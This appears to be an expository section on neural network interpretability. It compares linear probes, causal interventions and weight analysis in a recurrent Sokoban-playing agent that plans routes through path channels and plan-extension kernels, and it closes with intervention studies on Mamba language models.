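Recording more activity can't replace these interventions. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* includes two networks in which every unit has the same activity at every moment, although one uses input modulation for its first input and the other uses selection vector modulation. Both networks hold two copies of this input, one present in both contexts and the other present only when the input is relevant. In the first network, the context-dependent copy drives the decision. In the second, the permanent copy drives it through a connection that the cue weakens to zero when the input is irrelevant. The decision receives the same signal in both networks, so they can't be distinguished using any decoder, TDR plot or model fitted to the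 activity. They can be distinguished by examining the weights or by perturbing activity along the context-dependent copy, which changes the decision only in the first network.

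## Do linear probes reveal the computation in larger recurrent agents?

Most of the networks discussed so far have no more than a few hundred units and do a task with four variables. For one larger network, an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, we can compare linear probes, interventions along the probes' directions, and an analysis of the weights. The probes came first, so we can use the weight analysis to check the probe results.

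### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and a small penalty for each step. It had no built-in game model or search algorithm.

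Its architecture is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Three recurrent layers each keep 32 channels, and a channel is a map of the board with one value per square. To update a square, a layer combines the values at that square and its eight neighbours, using 3-by-3 kernels of weights that are the same everywhere on the board. Each layer has a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$, which change as follows:

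$$c_{new} = f \odot c_{old} + i \odot j, \qquad h_{new} = o \odot \tanh(c_{new})$$

As before, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ depend on the current observation, the layer's own previous $h$ and the $h$ of the layer below (for the bottom layer, the top layer's $h$). All three layers update three times before every move, and each round of updates is called a tick.

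Two teams trained separate networks with this architecture. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that solves 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 1.29 million parameters that solves 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium ones.

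### Decoding future moves

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store a plan square by square. For each square, one probe had to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another had to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depended on what the agent did in the rest of the episode, so the researchers could only determine them once it had ended.

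The correct answer is "never" for most squares, so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which for each answer combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Their F1 scores, averaged over the five answers, are as follows.

| What the probe reads | Agent direction | Box direction |
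|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Observation, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Second layer's cell state, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Second layer's cell state, 3 by 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The one-square probe has only 160 weights, so it can't compute a route by itself. Adding the neighbouring squares to its input hardly improves its predictions, which suggests that the network stores its information about a square at that square.

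The baseline is rather weak, though. A probe on the observation uses only one small patch of the board, while the cell state at a square includes information from far away, as it might in an untrained network too. Bush and colleagues also probed the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and the scores rose mostly near the beginning. So training seems to matter, although part of the rise could come from changes in the agent's behaviour, since a barely trained agent's moves are probably harder to predict.

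They also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of actions. They trained a probe on a layer's entire cell state to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. It did only slightly better than a probe trained on the observation, despite having 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes. The network seems to store a map of routes but no linearly readable record of when it will take each step.

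Taufeeque and colleagues probed their network on hard levels and got F1 scores of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. But a similar probe scored 84.5% on medium levels in a network without recurrence, which solved fewer levels and had to compute its plan from scratch at every move. We therefore learn little from the probe's score about how a network arrives at its plan, or whether it improves the plan over time.

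### What happens with extra time

To study how the plan develops, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps (15 ticks) of 1,000 episodes while the network kept running. The decoded plan became steadily better at predicting what the agent would eventually do.

Plots of the decoded directions showed several routes growing at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a short route was impossible, a longer one often replaced it. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network does something like a bidirectional search, which extends paths from both ends until they meet. The plots were selected examples, so they are at best weak evidence for this conclusion.

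Specially designed levels give more systematic evidence. The agent starts beside a box that it could immediately push onto a target, but doing so would block the corridor to another box. If the network extends a route backwards from the far end, the route has to reach the entrance before the agent moves, so longer corridors should require more time, and they did. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps when it was 14 squares long.

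Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent often gained time by walking in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step costs a penalty. The decoded plan was worse than usual when these circles began, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at matched times in other episodes. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside the circles. A poor plan has more room to improve, so the faster rise alone doesn't show that the agent walks in circles in order to plan. A better test was to hold the agent still for six steps, which removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Six extra steps also raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%.

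### Changing the plan along probe directions

To test whether the decoded plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the cell state at every square of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

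This worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's own routes, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for box routes. Random vectors of similar length succeeded in about 30% of cases on average, except for boxes in the third layer, where they succeeded in 4%. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing activity on the short route, but the probe vectors did much better. Similar interventions, at suitable layers and strengths, also enabled the agent to solve corridor levels that it normally failed unless given extra time, an improvement that general disruption would be unlikely to produce.

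Taufeeque and colleagues tested single squares in about 24,000 situations from hard levels. For a probe vector $p$, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's output to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{|p|^2}\,\max(0,\; \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

If the output is 2, $\alpha$ is 30 and the squared length of $p$ is 4, this adds $7p$, which raises the output by 28. The intervention also sets the outputs for the other directions to zero. The average effect is the share of cases in which the agent's action changed as intended. The best-case effect counts a case as a success if any of the alternatives worked, because some of the requested pushes would have ruined the level.

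| Decoded variable | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target is filled next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Two variables with F1 scores above 70% had almost no effect on the agent's actions. But Bush and colleagues had redirected the agent almost every time using the vectors for its own direction. In their levels, the agent had to walk to another part of the board, and they changed the whole short route at every step. In the hard levels, the agent was often pushing a box, and the box's planned direction then determined where the agent went. Changing only one square also left the rest of the old plan in place. So the effect in the table may be weak because the agent's own route matters only at certain times.

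### Single channels that hold the plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the weights of the same network that was probed in 2024. It examines all 96 channels of the hidden state and identifies 59 "path channels", which contain parts of a planned path. Twenty show where boxes will move, ten show where the agent will move, and 29 combine several directions. A channel for "box right", for instance, is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. We can therefore read much of the plan from single channels, without fitting a probe.

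They checked these labels by regressing each channel on five features of the current board and 12 features of future moves, the same direction of regression as in TDR. The predicted and actual activity had an average correlation of 0.66 for box channels and 0.51 for agent channels. With only the features of the current board, the average correlation was below 0.20. The labels capture something about the future but leave much of the activity unexplained. The 21 channels that the researchers couldn't label still had a correlation of 0.40, not far below the 0.48 for channels that combine directions.

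An ablation gives stronger evidence. At each step, it erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute those channels from the current observation. This is less likely to produce unnatural activity than holding the channels at zero. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

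The 2025 paper concludes that the probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This conclusion seems too strong for the box probe. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% at best for the probe, and the confidence intervals overlap. For the agent's own direction, the difference was much larger, 53.2% compared with 20.7%.

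The eight channels that represent only the next action had even higher scores, around 99%. They come just before the network's output, so changing them is almost the same as changing the action. A large causal effect is good evidence that the network uses a channel, but it doesn't show that the channel holds a long-term plan.

The probe directions succeeded, whereas adding activity along a decoding axis had little effect in Langdon and Engel's experiment. The path channels may explain the difference. When a few channels carry most of a variable, the decoder's weights and the pattern that the variable produces are much more likely to point in similar directions than when a network spreads each variable over all its units.

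### Kernels that extend the plan

The weights between path channels show how the network builds a route. Suppose a box stands on the first square of a row and a target on the seventh. To move the box there, the agent must push it right from each of squares 1 to 6. The kernels that process the observation first activate the "box right" channel at squares 1 and 6. One kernel then copies this activity one square to the right, extending the route forwards from the box, and another copies it one square to the left, extending the route backwards from the target. After both kernels are applied once, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active. After they are applied again, all six squares are active.

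This example is simplified, but Taufeeque and colleagues found both patterns of weights when they averaged the kernels between path channels. Other kernels pass activity from one direction to another, for example from "box down" to "box right", so that a route can turn. These kernels have smaller weights, so the network continues in a straight line when it can. At targets and walls, negative contributions stop the route from extending too far.

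The same kernels can also undo part of a route. When a route runs into a wall, the activity there becomes negative, and the kernels spread the negative values back along the route until another direction can take over. The researchers tested this by making the values at the wall positive. When a route would otherwise have been weakened, this kept it active in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in channels for the next few moves, where negative values also have other functions.

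If two routes lead from the same square, the channels for the two directions inhibit each other, and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the competing channels left both routes active.

Knowing the kernels let the researchers predict how the network would respond to changes that no one had tried. In large levels, activity along a route faded before the two ends met. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 should make it last longer, and it did. The original network solved zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares, and the altered one solved them up to 25 by 25. (Both needed a probe in place of the original output layer, which only accepts boards of 10 by 10.)

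The mechanism also implies that the network selects the route that connects first and most strongly, even if it isn't the shortest. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly finished routes of 13 and seven squares, each two squares from completion, and the agent took the longer one.

### What the probes missed

Bush and colleagues were largely right about the overall process. Their plots suggested that routes grow from both ends, and the forward and backward kernels explain how this can happen. Taufeeque and colleagues found these kernels in their own network, not the one Bush and colleagues studied, but they also found similar kernels in four more networks that they trained from different starting weights.

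The probes missed some of the plan because they were trained to predict only the next push from each square. If two boxes will cross a square in different directions, the second push has no label, but the network represents both pushes. It has short-term channels for roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for moves up to about 50 steps ahead. The second push stays in a long-term channel while the first push inhibits the second's short-term channel. Once the agent has made the first push, the inhibition ends and the second push moves into the short-term channel.

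A plot with one arrow per square also hides competition between routes, because it shows only the highest-scoring direction. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network held several plans at the same time or had a way to choose between them. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. They had looked for a separate signal for the value of each plan and found none, although a linear probe on an entire layer predicted the network's estimate of future reward with an R-squared of at least 0.977. The weight analysis of the same network found both competing routes and the inhibition that settles the competition. The strength of a route's activity partly serves the function that Taufeeque and colleagues had expected of a separate value signal.

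Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation search must involve. The network compares routes by their strength, which doesn't measure their total length, as the experiment with the longer route shows. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimises for some goal. They have strong evidence for a planning process, but less direct evidence that path activity acts as a learned value function. They also can't yet explain what determines when the agent switches from one box to another, or why small changes to a level sometimes alter its route.

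This network's weights were unusually easy to interpret. Many of its channels have a recognisable meaning, and because it applies the same kernels at every square, one small set of weights describes how the network extends a route anywhere on the board. A fully connected network of similar size would have neither advantage. Even so, interpreting the weights depended on knowing what the channels represent, and the probes had already shown that future moves were worth investigating.

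### Recurrent language models

Mamba models are language models that carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next, much as an RNN does. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) describes interventions on four of them, with between 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The experiments alter the gates, the inputs or the step size of the state update in selected channels or heads (groups of channels), then compare the effect with the effect of altering random sets of the same size.

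In the older Mamba-1, the effect of the selected channels was stable with only three random seeds. In Mamba-2, the effect of the selected heads was closer to the variation among randomly chosen sets of heads, and the main comparisons used 30 seeds. The paper concludes that the causal localisation in Mamba-2 is not unique, so finding one set of heads that matters doesn't show that they are the only circuit for the behaviour.

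Interventions with the same name can also do different things in the two versions. Setting the gate to one multiplies the signal by 1 in Mamba-2 but by about 0.73 in Mamba-1, where the gate value first passes through a nonlinearity. Setting the step-size input to zero in Mamba-2 doesn't stop the state from updating, because a learned constant still determines the step size.
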